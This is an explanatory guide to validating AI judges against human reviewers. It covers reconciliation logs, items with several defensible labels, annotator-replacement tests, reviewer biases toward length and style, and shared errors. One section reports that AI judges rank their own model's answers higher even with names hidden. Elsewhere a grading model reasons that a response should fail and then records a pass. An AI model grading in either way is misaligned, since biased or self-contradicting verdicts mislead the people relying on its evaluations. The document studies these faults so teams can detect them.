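A reconciliation log lets other people see how each final label came about. It needs an entry for every item with more than one human label, including those on which the reviewers agreed, because someone may later change an agreed label. An entry could look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Item code | K7Q2 |
| Original labels | Reviewer 1: unsafe; reviewer 2: safe |
| Who settled it, and how | Adjudicator, working alone |
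| What that person saw | The response and both labels, without names or reasons |
| Final label | Unsafe |
| Reason | The third paragraph recommends doubling the dose |
| Date and time | Before anyone opened the key |

The original labels are the most important part of the log, and nobody should overwrite them. Readers can use them to recalculate the result under a unanimity rule, under a majority vote if there were at least three reviewers, or with one reviewer's labels alone, as Kanaan and colleagues did. The other fields help explain any differences. If a judge's accuracy falls from 92% to 85% when a reader leaves out the labels that one adjudicator chose, the reader can start by checking the reasons recorded in the log.

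Davide and Collovà released their labelling instructions, each reviewer's labels, the disagreements and the three rules for settling them. A team that cannot publish the responses, perhaps because they contain medical details, can still publish the item codes and labels. The team should write its rules before reconciliation begins and record any exceptions, since a rule written afterwards can be fitted to the answer the team prefers.

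## Items with more than one defensible label

Every reconciliation method is meant to produce one label per item, even when two careful reviewers could reasonably disagree. How meaningful that label is depends on why the reviewers disagreed.

Some disagreements come from slips, such as missing the sentence that states a dose, and reconciliation can correct them. Others come from an unclear instruction, such as the category name "no regression" in Davide and Collovà's study, and the team can fix those only by rewriting the instruction.

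A third group of items supports more than one label even when reviewers read carefully and understand the instructions. Suppose a user asks a chatbot how much paracetamol to take, and it gives the standard adult dose without asking the user's age. That answer is safe for an adult but not for a small child, and the conversation doesn't show which the user is. Two reviewers who disagree about the label will probably settle on one if they discuss it, but only because one of them gives way.

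The team could tell reviewers to assume that users are adults. Their labels would then agree, but only because the team had decided what to measure, so the agreement wouldn't show that the labels were right.

A team can find items with more than one defensible label by asking reviewers, before they see each other's labels, to mark every label a careful person could defend. If both reviewers mark both "safe" and "unsafe", the item is open to either label. If each marks only one label and the two differ, the disagreement is more likely to come from a slip or an unclear instruction.

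### One label or every acceptable label

In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study items for which a single reviewer may consider several labels correct. They call this rating indeterminacy and attribute it to missing context, as in the paracetamol example, and to vague definitions of terms such as "toxic".

Most reviews use forced choice, in which a reviewer must pick one label. The alternative is to ask for a response set, meaning every label that could reasonably apply. For a yes-or-no question about toxicity, the possible sets are "toxic" alone, "not toxic" alone and both. The two formats are related as follows:

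share choosing "toxic" = share accepting only "toxic" + (share accepting both × chance that they settle on "toxic")

With more labels, the same calculation uses a table of the probabilities that a rater with a particular response set will pick each label in that set. Guerdan and colleagues call this table the forced-choice translation matrix. People and AI judges can have different matrices, so they can have the same response set for an item and still pick different labels when they have to choose one.

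The example below adapts one from the paper. It concerns one response, and the judges' percentages come from running each judge many times.

| | Only "toxic" | Only "not toxic" | Both | Choose "toxic" when forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 40% | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Judge A | 0% | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Judge B | 40% | 50% | 10% | 50% |

When forced to choose between two labels they accept, reviewers choose "not toxic" and both judges choose "toxic". Because of this difference, judge A matches the human forced-choice figure exactly and looks better than judge B, even though judge B's response sets are identical to the reviewers' and judge A never gives "toxic" as the only acceptable label.

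The difference matters if a company removes any response that at least half of reviewers would accept as toxic. Among people, 40% + 10% = 50% would accept that label, so the company should remove the response. Judge B's figure is also 50%, but judge A's is only 40%, so a company relying on judge A would leave the response up.

Guerdan and colleagues recommend comparing judges by how often each label appears in the response sets. "Toxic" appears in 50% of the human sets and "not toxic" in 60%. The figures are 40% and 100% for judge A, and 50% and 60% for judge B. The sum of the squared differences from the human figures is 0.1² + 0.4² = 0.17 for judge A and zero for judge B. (The paper gives 60% instead of 100% for judge A's second figure, but its own formula gives 100%, and judge B wins either way.)

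Collecting more forced choices would not show how many reviewers accept both labels. If 40% of reviewers choose "toxic", it may be that nobody accepts both labels, or that everyone does and 40% happened to pick "toxic". Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices determine the response sets (the labels each reviewer finds reasonable) only if the task is "fully specified", with a separate option for every possible set. A yes-or-no question meets this condition if it includes a "maybe" option that reviewers are told to choose whenever both answers are reasonable.

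### How often forced choice picks the wrong judge

Guerdan and colleagues tested eight commercial models as judges on 11 tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. Each model labelled every item ten times in each format. The researchers picked the best judge by various measures of agreement, then checked how well it filtered content and estimated how common a property was.

On the toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh by forced-choice agreement. Mistral Small was the best judge when measured against response sets, and Claude's filtering decisions were 30% less consistent with the human decisions.

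The existing datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers had to construct the human response sets in this comparison by assuming how often someone who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. In the example above, that figure is 10 out of 60, or about 17%. The researchers tried a range of values based on what they had measured in the AI judges. The 30% therefore shows how badly forced choice could mislead a team under a plausible assumption, but not how badly it does in practice.

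The differences between the judges are better established, because the models answered in both formats. On the fluency of summaries, the same figure ranged from 10% to 53% among three judges. That range is enough to make a comparison of judges misleading even if no human reviewer ever accepts both labels. Under that assumption, one measure that compares the spread of forced choices favoured GPT-3.5 Turbo, even though its estimate of the share of fluent summaries was 28 percentage points further off than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

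A team does not have to relabel everything. Guerdan and colleagues assumed that they had both kinds of label for only 100 items and used those to estimate the translation matrix for the rest. The judges they chose this way were almost as good as those chosen with full information. The method relies on people resolving open items in much the same way throughout a task, which the researchers acknowledge may not hold.

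### Comparing the judge with individual reviewers

A judge's agreement with the reviewers' majority label is hard to interpret without knowing how well a single reviewer would match it. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test that compares the judge with each reviewer in turn, and recommends at least three reviewers and 50 to 100 items.

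The test sets one reviewer aside and compares how well that reviewer and the judge each agree with the remaining reviewers. Suppose reviewer 1 labels an answer unsafe, while reviewers 2 and 3 and the judge label it safe. With reviewer 1 set aside, the judge matches both remaining reviewers and reviewer 1 matches neither, so the judge wins. With reviewer 2 set aside, the judge and reviewer 2 each match one of the remaining two, and the tie counts in favour of both.

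Repeating this for every item gives two rates for each reviewer: how often the judge did at least as well as the reviewer, and how often the reviewer did at least as well as the judge. The judge beats a reviewer if

judge's rate > reviewer's rate − ε

by a statistically significant margin. The allowance ε (epsilon) reflects the lower cost of using a judge. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the reviewers are experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers. After a correction for running several tests, the judge passes if it beats at least half the reviewers.

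The size of the allowance, ε, can decide the result. Suppose that on 100 items the judge does strictly better than a reviewer on 10, strictly worse on 15 and equally well on 75. The judge then does at least as well as the reviewer on 85% of items, and the reviewer does at least as well as the judge on 90%. The gap of 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.05. With ε = 0.2, the gap is three standard errors below ε, so the judge beats this reviewer. With ε = 0.1, it is only one standard error below, so the judge does not. In the paper's ten datasets, almost every judge passed with ε above 0.3 and almost every judge failed with ε below 0.05. A team should therefore choose ε before seeing any results.

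The test can give a very different impression from a raw score. On a task with 16 kinds of relationship between words, GPT-4o matched the majority label only 38% of the time but passed, because pairs of people agreed only 33% of the time. On a task comparing two chatbot conversations, it matched the majority 68% of the time and failed, despite a larger allowance. That dataset had only about two experts per item, so setting one aside usually left a single person to compare with, and the failure may reflect this noisy comparison more than GPT-4o's performance.

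Trying many judges also makes a pass more likely. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of grading student answers, reports results for about 56 combinations of model and prompt on each of 103 grading criteria. At least one combination passed the test on 90 of the criteria, but only 42% of all 5,787 combinations passed. A team that picks the best of 56 combinations should retest it on new items.

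The test uses individual labels but does not reward a judge for reflecting their variety. Calderon and colleagues prove that, when the score is the share of matching labels, a judge that always gives the majority label does at least as well as every reviewer on every item. If 60% of people would call each of 100 jokes offensive, that judge calls all 100 offensive, and its labels don't show that 40% of people disagree. They suggest a modified version of the test for subjective tasks in which minority opinions matter.

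### What a pass can hide

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the test, makes this limit explicit. Its main test is for studies that need one target label per item, not for studies of the disagreement itself. It takes three human labels for each item, replaces one at random with the judge's, and checks whether agreement falls too far. By default, disagreement may rise by a tenth of its original value. If the human labels have a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.60, disagreement is 0.40, so alpha may fall by 0.04. The check uses repeated random samples of the items, and the judge passes if alpha falls by no more than the allowed amount in at least 95% of them. Reviewers do not all have to label the same items.

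Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets. Even with the best prompt for each model, only 95 of 201 combinations of model and dataset passed. One dataset of small photographs had known correct labels. On that dataset, nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

The test is less informative when people hardly agree. The allowed loss grows with human disagreement, and in simulations a judge that answered at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. They also point out that it cannot detect errors the judge shares with the reviewers.

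A model can also pass overall but match some groups of reviewers poorly. On DICES-350, a set of conversations that people of different backgrounds rated for safety, four models passed when the researchers pooled all the labels. When they ran the test separately in 13 demographic groups, only Gemma 3 12B passed in every one. The other three all failed among Latinx reviewers. These three results are not independent, because they rely on the same human labels, and human agreement in the full dataset barely reached the recommended minimum. Still, the failures would matter to a team using one of these models to judge safety for the public.

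For studies of disagreement, Omar and colleagues offer a stricter version of the test that also fails a judge that makes the labels too uniform. A judge that always gives the majority label could easily pass the ordinary test but fail this one.

### Can clearer instructions remove the disagreement?

Rewriting a vague rule seems the obvious way to settle disagreements it causes among reviewers or judges. Han and Kim tested this on AI judges in *Agreement Without Alignment* (October 2026). They split each set of grading instructions into separate clauses and found those on which five judges from three companies disagreed most. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote these clauses using the judges' explanations and the items that had divided them, without seeing any human labels. As a control, it rewrote an equal number of other clauses in the same way.

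The table shows the results for summaries from SummEval. The last column is Kendall's tau between the judges' average scores and those of human experts.

| Instructions | Agreement among judges (alpha) | Agreement with experts (tau) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.577 | 0.501 |
| Disputed clauses rewritten | 0.646 | 0.494 |
| Other clauses rewritten | 0.572 | 0.516 |

Rewriting the disputed clauses made the judges agree more with each other, and the control shows that rewriting just any clause would not have had this effect. The rewriting did not detectably increase the judges' agreement with the experts, though the 95% interval for the change in tau runs from −0.037 to 0.021, so a small improvement is possible. Agreement with the experts was slightly higher in the control, but that difference could be due to chance.

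The rewriting had no clear effect on either kind of agreement in two other datasets, one of medical conversations and one of general chat. The edited criteria applied to only 15% of the medical items, so an effect there would have been hard to see.

Han and Kim suggest that the rewriting may have settled on a reading the experts did not hold. If "relevant" can mean "mentions the main point" or "contains nothing unnecessary", a rewrite that specifies one meaning will make the judges more consistent, whichever the experts had in mind. The editor also belonged to the same model family as three of the five judges, so those three may have been more likely to interpret its wording in the same way.

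The study shows that higher agreement among judges is no evidence that rewritten instructions express the intended meaning. It does not show that clarifying instructions is useless for human reviewers, because the experts labelled the summaries only under the original instructions. They might have agreed more with each other and with the judges after reading the revised text.

Some faulty instructions still leave only one defensible label. During Han and Kim's preliminary checks, one medical criterion passed a response only if it asked no follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded a response made up entirely of such questions, correctly explained that it should fail, and then recorded a pass. Simpler wording might well prevent that error.

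Disagreement can help the team find clauses with several reasonable readings, but someone with authority over the evaluation has to choose which reading applies. Han and Kim recommend deciding by a small set of human labels or the original instructions. If neither supports one reading over the others, the choice is a matter of policy, and the team should say so when it reports the results.

### The case for one label and the case for several

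Many uses of labels require a single label for each response. An app has to either show a response or block it, and a developer who wants to fix unsafe responses needs a list of them. The formulas for correcting a judge's failure rate also assume that each response is either safe or unsafe.

Keeping every label can also mean treating mistakes as defensible judgements. If four reviewers notice that an answer recommends ten times the correct dose and the fifth misses it, "unsafe" is a better description than "80% unsafe". In Guerdan and colleagues' simulations, random errors by reviewers had little effect on estimates of how common a property was, but errors that leaned towards one label distorted them considerably.

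A majority vote treats a three–two split and a unanimous decision as the same result. It also counts a judge as wrong for giving a label that two of the five reviewers chose. If the outvoted reviewers tend to come from one group, majority voting may remove that group's view from the whole dataset.

Recording only one label per item also keeps users from applying their own rules to ambiguous items, which they may want to treat differently. A children's education service might block anything that is toxic on some reasonable reading, while a research archive might remove only what is toxic on every reading. Guerdan and colleagues argue that whoever uses the judge should make this decision, rather than reviewers who each resolve it privately.

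The two aims conflict less than they seem to, because a team can always reduce several labels to one but cannot recover the originals from that one label. It can correct mistaken labels, keep the rest even where they differ, and apply a stated rule when it needs a single label.

### Ways to report open items

The simplest option is an extra category for items with more than one defensible label, much like the option to decline that Li and colleagues gave their reviewer. The category needs a precise definition, because "both labels are reasonable", "the conversation leaves out a necessary fact" and "I am not sure" are different answers. Without a definition, reviewers may use the category to avoid hard decisions. The category can also save labour. In Guerdan and colleagues' simulations, one label per item on a fully specified task was as useful for choosing a judge as three forced-choice labels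 per item.

A team can also report the results under each reading of the rule. Suppose reviewers find that 20 of 200 answers are clearly unsafe, 150 are clearly safe and 30 depend on how strictly one reads the rule. A judge flags 18 of the clearly unsafe answers, 5 of the clearly safe ones and 24 of the remaining 30.

| Treatment of the 30 open answers | Unsafe rate | Judge's agreement with reviewers |
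|---|---|---|
| All unsafe (strict reading) | 25% | 93.5% |
| All safe (lenient reading) | 10% | 84.5% |
| Either label counts as correct | 10% to 25% | 96.5% |
| Left out | 11.8% | 95.9% |

The judge evidently follows something close to the strict reading. Its unsafe rate is 23.5%, and anyone who prefers the lenient reading would need to correct that figure before using it. Accepting either label gives the highest agreement partly because it counts the judge as correct on all 30 of those answers. Leaving them out avoids this inflation but also removes the items on which the choice of judge may matter most.

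Publishing the full distribution of labels preserves the most information but requires more reviewers. If three of five people call an answer unsafe, the 95% interval for the share of all similar reviewers who would call it unsafe runs from about 15% to 95%. Five labels per item can be enough to estimate an average over hundreds of items, but they give little information about any single item. A team with only two or three reviewers will usually learn more by asking them to mark every acceptable label.

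The distribution of human labels is hard to compare with a judge's, because running a judge ten times shows how much its verdict varies from run to run, which need not resemble the differences between people. A judge could label an item "unsafe" in six runs out of ten because it is erratic, while six people out of ten choose that label because they hold a stricter view of the rule. Even though the percentages match, the people would probably give the same answers the next day, while the judge's verdicts might change.

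## Whether a blinded reviewer is an impartial one

Reports of blinded reviews often rely on an argument that they leave unstated:

1. Reviewers who know neither the source of a response nor the judge's verdict cannot act on them.
2. Acting on them is the only partiality that matters.
3. The reviewers' labels are therefore impartial, and a judge that matches them is reliable.

*LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) uses a typical blinded review. Two doctoral students in security labelled 50 findings from tools that search software for flaws, without seeing the AI judge's decisions. They agreed with each other on all 50 and with the judge on 48, and the paper concludes that the judge is reliable. That conclusion is reasonable because the question was whether each finding matched a documented vulnerability, which depends little on taste. The same procedure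 would provide much weaker evidence of reliability if the students had been choosing the better of two explanations.

In an evaluation, a reviewer is impartial if they are equally likely to give a favourable label to responses that are equally good by the study's criteria. A reviewer can be partial even without knowing who wrote the responses.

A blinded reviewer can still act on a guess. A reviewer may recognise a model by its style, and one who wrote the judge's instructions can often predict its verdict. But a guess about the source doesn't always decide the label. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 annotators compared AI answers with real answers from an online platform. They thought a model's direct answer looked less human in 93.3% of comparisons, yet preferred it in 60.4%. The annotators evidently liked something about answers they suspected a machine had written, although answering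 both questions on the same screen may have affected the results.

The claim that no other partiality matters is much weaker, because reviewers have preferences that need no knowledge of the source.

### Preferences for length and style

Suppose two models each answer 90% of questions correctly, make errors independently, and differ only in that one writes longer answers. On 82% of questions, both are right or both are wrong. Reviewers always pick the correct answer when only one is correct, and otherwise pick the longer one 60% of the time. The model with longer answers wins 0.09 + 0.82 × 0.60 = 58.2% of comparisons, although the two are equally accurate. Hiding the models' names doesn't remove this bias, because the reviewers are responding to length. Adding reviewers with the same preference only makes the wrong result look more certain. The problem also grows as the models improve, because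 both answers are correct more often and reviewers then choose partly by length.

Practising attorneys strongly favoured longer documents in *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 wrote legal documents at three levels of quality, which the researchers set through the prompt, and the attorneys compared them in pairs. Because one model wrote everything, the attorneys had no difference in source to detect. But the better document was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs, so the researchers generated longer versions of the weaker documents and had 12 of the attorneys judge 300 of their original pairs again.

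| Pair | Judgments | Chose "excellent" when it was longer | Chose "excellent" when it was shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent and intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent and good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

If reversing the lengths changed only the effect of length, that effect is half the difference between 70.3% and 43.7%, or 13.3 percentage points. The excellent documents would then win 57.0% of comparisons at equal length. So about two-thirds of their original 20.3-point advantage over an even split was associated with length.

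Yang and colleagues do not attribute all of this to bias, because a longer document may contain more useful analysis, and generating a new version may have changed its quality in other ways. In the original comparisons, the attorneys were not clearly more likely to choose the better document when the gap in length was larger. They may have responded to which document was longer, but not much to the size of the gap.

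The same uncertainty affects absolute ratings. In *Guideline-Concordant Answer Quality of Five Large Language Models on Indication Criteria*, a study of questions about hip replacement, doubling an answer's length was associated with 16 times the odds of a higher accuracy rating, or 10 times after adjusting for which model wrote the answer. Some answers were very short (GPT-4's averaged 62 words), so doubling the length may often have added a relevant criterion. The study can't rule out that length also improved the raters' general impression.

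Formatting matters too. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. Answers with more bold text and more varied vocabulary tended to win, even after the researchers accounted for length, other style features and which models wrote the answers. An increase of one standard deviation in bold text was associated with 11% higher odds of winning, which would raise a 50% chance to about 52.6%. A model that always uses more bold text would have this small advantage in every vote.

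A confident tone can make errors harder to notice. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 people one AI explanation each and asked whether its reasoning contained an error. When the explanation used words such as "might" and "perhaps", 50.4% reported an error. The share fell to 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with words such as "definitely" and "obvious". These figures appear to include explanations without errors, so part of the fall could reflect fewer false alarms. But the effect was strongest for explanations that left out a step, so confident wording probably also made people miss some real errors.

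Expertise doesn't remove these preferences. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) collected 26,804 blinded comparisons from more than 736 clinicians and found that the preferred answers were systematically longer. The clinicians' top-ranked model, GPT-OSS 120B, failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, compared with 7.2% for the runner-up, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models did not all face the same cases, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but a high rank evidently doesn't guarantee safety.

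Elhassan and colleagues also report that surface features predicted clinicians' choices slightly better than safety scores did (0.588 against 0.551 on a measure of fit from 0 to 1). This is weaker evidence of superficial judgment than it sounds, because the surface features include the clinicians' own ratings of clarity and completeness, and an incomplete medical answer can be dangerous. The two sets of features also overlap heavily, since together they reach only 0.731. The chosen answer was no better on harmlessness in 46.0% of comparisons, but it was worse in only 4.0%. In the other 42.0%, the two answers had equal harmlessness scores, so clinicians had to choose on some other basis.

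Whether a reviewer's preference for longer answers counts as partiality depends on what the review is meant to measure. The preference is part of the finding if a company wants to know which answers its users like, but it distorts the result if the company wants to know which model makes fewer mistakes. Style influences reviewers less when they are asked a narrow question, such as "Does this answer contain a false statement?", than when they are asked "Which answer is better?"

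A team can also adjust for style statistically. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted for every style feature they measured, 36 of 116 models moved by at least ten places, and GPT-OSS 120B fell 48 places. But comparisons with outside benchmarks did not show that the adjusted ranking measured ability any better. As with the orthodontic answers, the adjustment may have removed real quality along with bias. The researchers sensibly advise publishing both rankings, since a model that leads in both has a stronger claim to be the best than one whose lead depends on the adjustment. Where the budget allows, having reviewers judge some pairs again with the lengths reversed, as the attorneys did, is a more direct test of whether length affects their judgments.

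Comparing an AI judge with human reviewers can't reveal a preference they share. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges, the judges chose the longer response more often than people did, by 4.7 percentage points on average, though two of them, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini, chose it about two points less often. Because this measure uses human choices as the baseline, a judge that matched people exactly would show no length bias, however much people favoured long answers. People's preference for longer responses varied by language and was strongest in Hindi, where they chose the longer response in 85.6% of comparisons for relevance.

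### Self-preference with the names hidden

AI judges can favour their own model's answers without seeing any names. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 clinical questions from physicians, then had each model rank all eight answers to every question. They measured self-preference by comparing the ranks that different judges gave the same answer:

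self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model's own judge

If the other judges rank an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, that model's self-preference is +2 positions. Writing better answers doesn't raise a model's score on this measure, because every judge ranks the same text.

On 200 of the questions, the judges ranked the answers both with and without the models' names. Self-preference was +1.240 positions with the names hidden and 0.094 lower with them shown (95% interval for the change −0.148 to −0.040), so hiding the names did not reduce it. Across all 620 questions, every judge favoured its own answers, by between 0.32 positions (Qwen 3.8 27B) and 2.94 (GPT-5.6 Sol). Removing the grading criteria made little difference.

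A judge may favor answers written in its own style. It may also repeat its own mistakes when grading. For example, a model that has learned the wrong dose of a drug could write that dose in an answer and then mark it as correct. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. The physicians haven't finished reviewing the answers, so no one knows yet which judges come closest to expert opinion.

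The result applies to human reviewers only by analogy, since they have not usually written the AI outputs they review. The closest case is a team that has spent months training a model to answer the way its members like. They might well prefer that model's answers even with every name removed, and outside reviewers would be less likely to share their taste. For AI judges, Ansari and colleagues recommend using models from several developers and reporting each judge's results separately.

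### Errors that reviewers and the judge share

Suppose that, out of 100 answers, ten lack a citation they need and 20 others cite papers that don't exist. If neither the reviewers nor the judge look anything up, they may all flag the ten missing citations and accept the 20 invented ones. Agreement is then 100% and kappa is 1, but everyone has missed 20 of the 30 faults. Blinding doesn't help, because nobody was reacting to a name or a verdict. The physicians in Ben Shitrit and colleagues' study came close to this. They were no less satisfied with one model even though most of its citations did not exist.

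High agreement can therefore support a narrower conclusion than papers draw from it. In *Verified Misguidance* (2026), GPT-4o mini classified the citation failures of AI search systems. Its kappa with the majority label of three human annotators ranged from 0.79 to 0.88 across five tasks, and the paper treats its classifications as reliable partly on that basis. The figures are good evidence that the judge applies the categories much as people do, but they would be just as high if the same citations deceived both the judge and the annotators.

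Park and colleagues found that people and AI models have trouble with the same kind of error. They checked explanations for mistakes, planted one fault in each (a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail), and gave the same explanations to people and to six models.

| Planted fault | People who reported an error | Detection by the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Missing step | 39.4% | 30–68% |
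| Contradiction | 69.0% | 70–94% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 50–88% |

Missing steps were hardest for both people and models to spot, probably because a missing step, unlike a contradiction or an invented detail, isn't on the page to notice. About 15.5% of people also reported an error in explanations that had none, so even the 39.4% includes some lucky guesses. Some readers may not have overlooked the missing step but considered it too obvious to mention. The study compares rates for each kind of fault but doesn't show how often people and models missed the same individual faults.

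Planting faults is also the best remedy, because it gives the team a correct answer that depends on neither the reviewers nor the judge. If reviewers catch 12 of 30 planted faults, the team knows that they miss many faults of that kind, however often they agree with the judge. The 95% interval for their catch rate is wide, from about 23% to 59%, and planted faults may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones. The team should mix these items into the packet unmarked and exclude them from the judge's agreement figure.

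When the models' instructions listed the kinds of error to look for, their detection of missing steps rose from 31% under a general instruction to 79%, with no more false alarms. Telling the models to concentrate on missing steps raised detection to 90%, but they then wrongly flagged half of the sound explanations. A checklist of error types might also help human reviewers, although the study did not test this.

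An answer key can help too, if it is right. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, examined 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a popular chatbot test, and found that 15 of the reference answers, which GPT-4 had written, were wrong or inconsistent. Giving reviewers and the judge the same material ensures that they do the same task, but it also exposes them to the same mistakes. For example, one reference answer gave the area of a triangle as 0 when it is 3, and reviewers and a judge who trusted it would agree that every correct response was wrong.

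When given correct answers written by people, the judges improved most where they had been weakest. On questions that GPT-4o had answered incorrectly, its agreement with human graders on individual responses rose from 0.21 to 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement. This supports the idea that a judge tends to accept errors it would make itself.

Adding more AI judges is a poorer remedy because the judges share errors. Hossain and colleagues found that in up to 28% of comparisons between systems, one system looked significantly better when the judges were treated as independent, but not when their shared errors were taken into account. They advise using trusted examples to choose the voting method, which again requires some items with known answers.

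### Reviewers with a stake in the result

Reviewers who know a study's expected result can favour it even without knowing the source of any item. Suppose a team expects safety training to make a model's answers more cautious. A reviewer who knows this may assume a cautious answer was written after training and give it the benefit of the doubt. This can happen even when file names and model names are removed, because the effect under study is visible in the text. Reviewers who haven't heard the prediction are less likely to do this.

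Source blinding also does more to protect the comparison between two models from bias than to protect the failure rate reported for either. Suppose two models each give 100 answers, of which eight are clearly evasive and 12 are borderline. An author who hopes to show that evasion is common may count every borderline answer and report 20% for both models. Another who hopes to show that it is rare may count none of them and report 8%. Both authors treat the two models equally, which is the purpose of the blinding, but one reports a rate two and a half times the other's.

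Authors often grade material in their own studies, as Atasoy and colleagues did with the benchmark labels they suspected of being wrong. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), which compares models with people at marking errors and propaganda techniques in text, the researchers themselves checked some of the models' marks. The marks they accepted as correct overlapped with human annotators' marks by only 24% on a strict measure and 51% on a looser one. The annotators may have missed many errors, the researchers may have been generous to the models, or there may be several reasonable ways to mark the same text. The researchers also checked a sample of the human marks and found their quality uneven, which makes it plausible that the annotators missed errors. But using graders with no part in the study would have made it easier to dismiss the possibility that the grading was generous.

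Using outside reviewers is the obvious way to avoid bias from a stake in the result. They still need clear instructions, and if the authors answer their questions case by case, the answers can reflect the authors' preferences. A protocol fixed in advance prevents this by stating how to treat borderline items, though a biased rule in the protocol will still bias the labels. If only the authors have the specialist knowledge to review the items, they can at least have an outsider label a random sample of the packet and publish both sets of labels.

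### Reviewers who consult a language model

A reviewer who can't see the judge's verdict can get a very similar one by pasting the response into a chatbot. Suppose a reviewer working alone would agree with the judge on 80% of items, and the chatbot would agree with it on 95%. If the reviewer copies the chatbot's answer for a third of the items, agreement rises to 85%. The team would see this as better evidence for the judge, though a person has checked only two-thirds of the items. Copying resembles anchoring, except that the team doesn't know it has happened.

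There is good evidence that people doing paid online tasks use AI for written answers. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from online workers, 44 had noticed workers using language models. The share was 60% among those with more than five years of experience, which suggests that newer researchers may be missing some cases. The paper also cites an earlier study in which 34% of participants on Prolific, a large recruitment site, admitted using language models for open-ended questions. Nine of the 155 researchers said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

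These figures concern written answers and may not apply to labels. Ticking "safe" or "unsafe" takes less effort than writing a paragraph, so reviewers have less reason to ask for help. A copied label is also harder to detect because it has no writing style. Researchers who noticed AI use most often cited a machine-like style and unusually fast completion. A reviewer who wants to understand a difficult technical response may also consult a chatbot without thinking of it as cheating.

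The instructions should therefore say which tools reviewers may use. Krumdick and colleagues let their graders consult any outside resource except language-model chatbots, and gave them a correct solution for every question, which removed much of the temptation to use one. A ban alone is hard to enforce. Velutharambath and colleagues point out that warnings may even prompt people to use AI, and that disabling copy and paste only makes using it less convenient. Supervised sessions are safer but cost more. A team can also include a few items that popular chatbots get wrong and careful people get right. A reviewer who repeats the chatbots' mistakes on several of these items has probably used one.

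### When human evaluations contradict each other

Even careful human labelling can give different results when another team repeats it. Huidrom and Belz (2025), in *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations*, studied sets of three comparable human evaluations of language systems. Each set had an original evaluation and two attempts to reproduce it, with contradictory conclusions about whether its results held up. An AI judge could therefore look accurate when compared with one reproduction and poor when compared with the other.

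This is a serious limit on human labels as a standard. Blinding both reproductions would not have made them agree if, for example, one group of reviewers had misunderstood the scale. Even with the correct answer in front of them, Krumdick and colleagues' three graders gave unanimous labels in only 54% of cases.

In each of the sets that Huidrom and Belz studied, several methods of AI judging agreed strongly with one another and with one reproduction, and disagreed strongly with the other. They conclude that a group of AI judges can be used to check contradictory human results when the pattern is this clear. The pattern seems a fair reason to look for a mistake in the reproduction that disagrees, such as a reversed scale or careless reviewers. It is weaker evidence that the other reproduction is right, because AI judges can agree through shared errors, and the reviewers in that reproduction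 may have favored the same kinds of output as the AI judges. Using the result to validate the same judges would also be circular.

A team can check how stable its reference labels are by giving a new group of reviewers part of the packet and the same instructions. If the judge agrees with one group on 90% of items and with the other on 75%, readers need both figures. The team can then look for the cause of the difference in the reviewers' reasons or in their results on planted items.

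### Why blinding is still worth doing

These faults do not justify showing reviewers the names or the verdicts. Showing the names would not remove the preference for length or the shared errors, and it would add loyalty and prejudice. Readers in Haverals and Martin's experiment changed their choices when the labels changed, and *Label Over Logic?* (2026) reports that cues about the source biased people more than language models when judging faulty arguments. People's confidence varied little, so asking reviewers how sure they are is unlikely to expose such a bias.

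Blinding also takes less time and money than the other remedies. A short script can remove the names and verdicts from thousands of items, while outside experts, supervised sessions and planted faults all require money or time for each study. Staged disclosure recovers most of what reviewers lose by not seeing the judge's reasoning.

Hiding the models' names also makes the remaining faults easier to investigate. If reviewers can see the names and prefer the model that writes longer answers, the cause could be the model's reputation or the length or accuracy of its answers. If they can't see or guess the names, reputation can't be the cause, and the team can test the other two by reversing which model's answers are longer and checking the facts. Similarly, if reviewers agree with a judge without having seen or worked out its verdicts, they did not copy those verdicts. The agreement may still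 come from a shared taste or mistake, which planted items can help to reveal.
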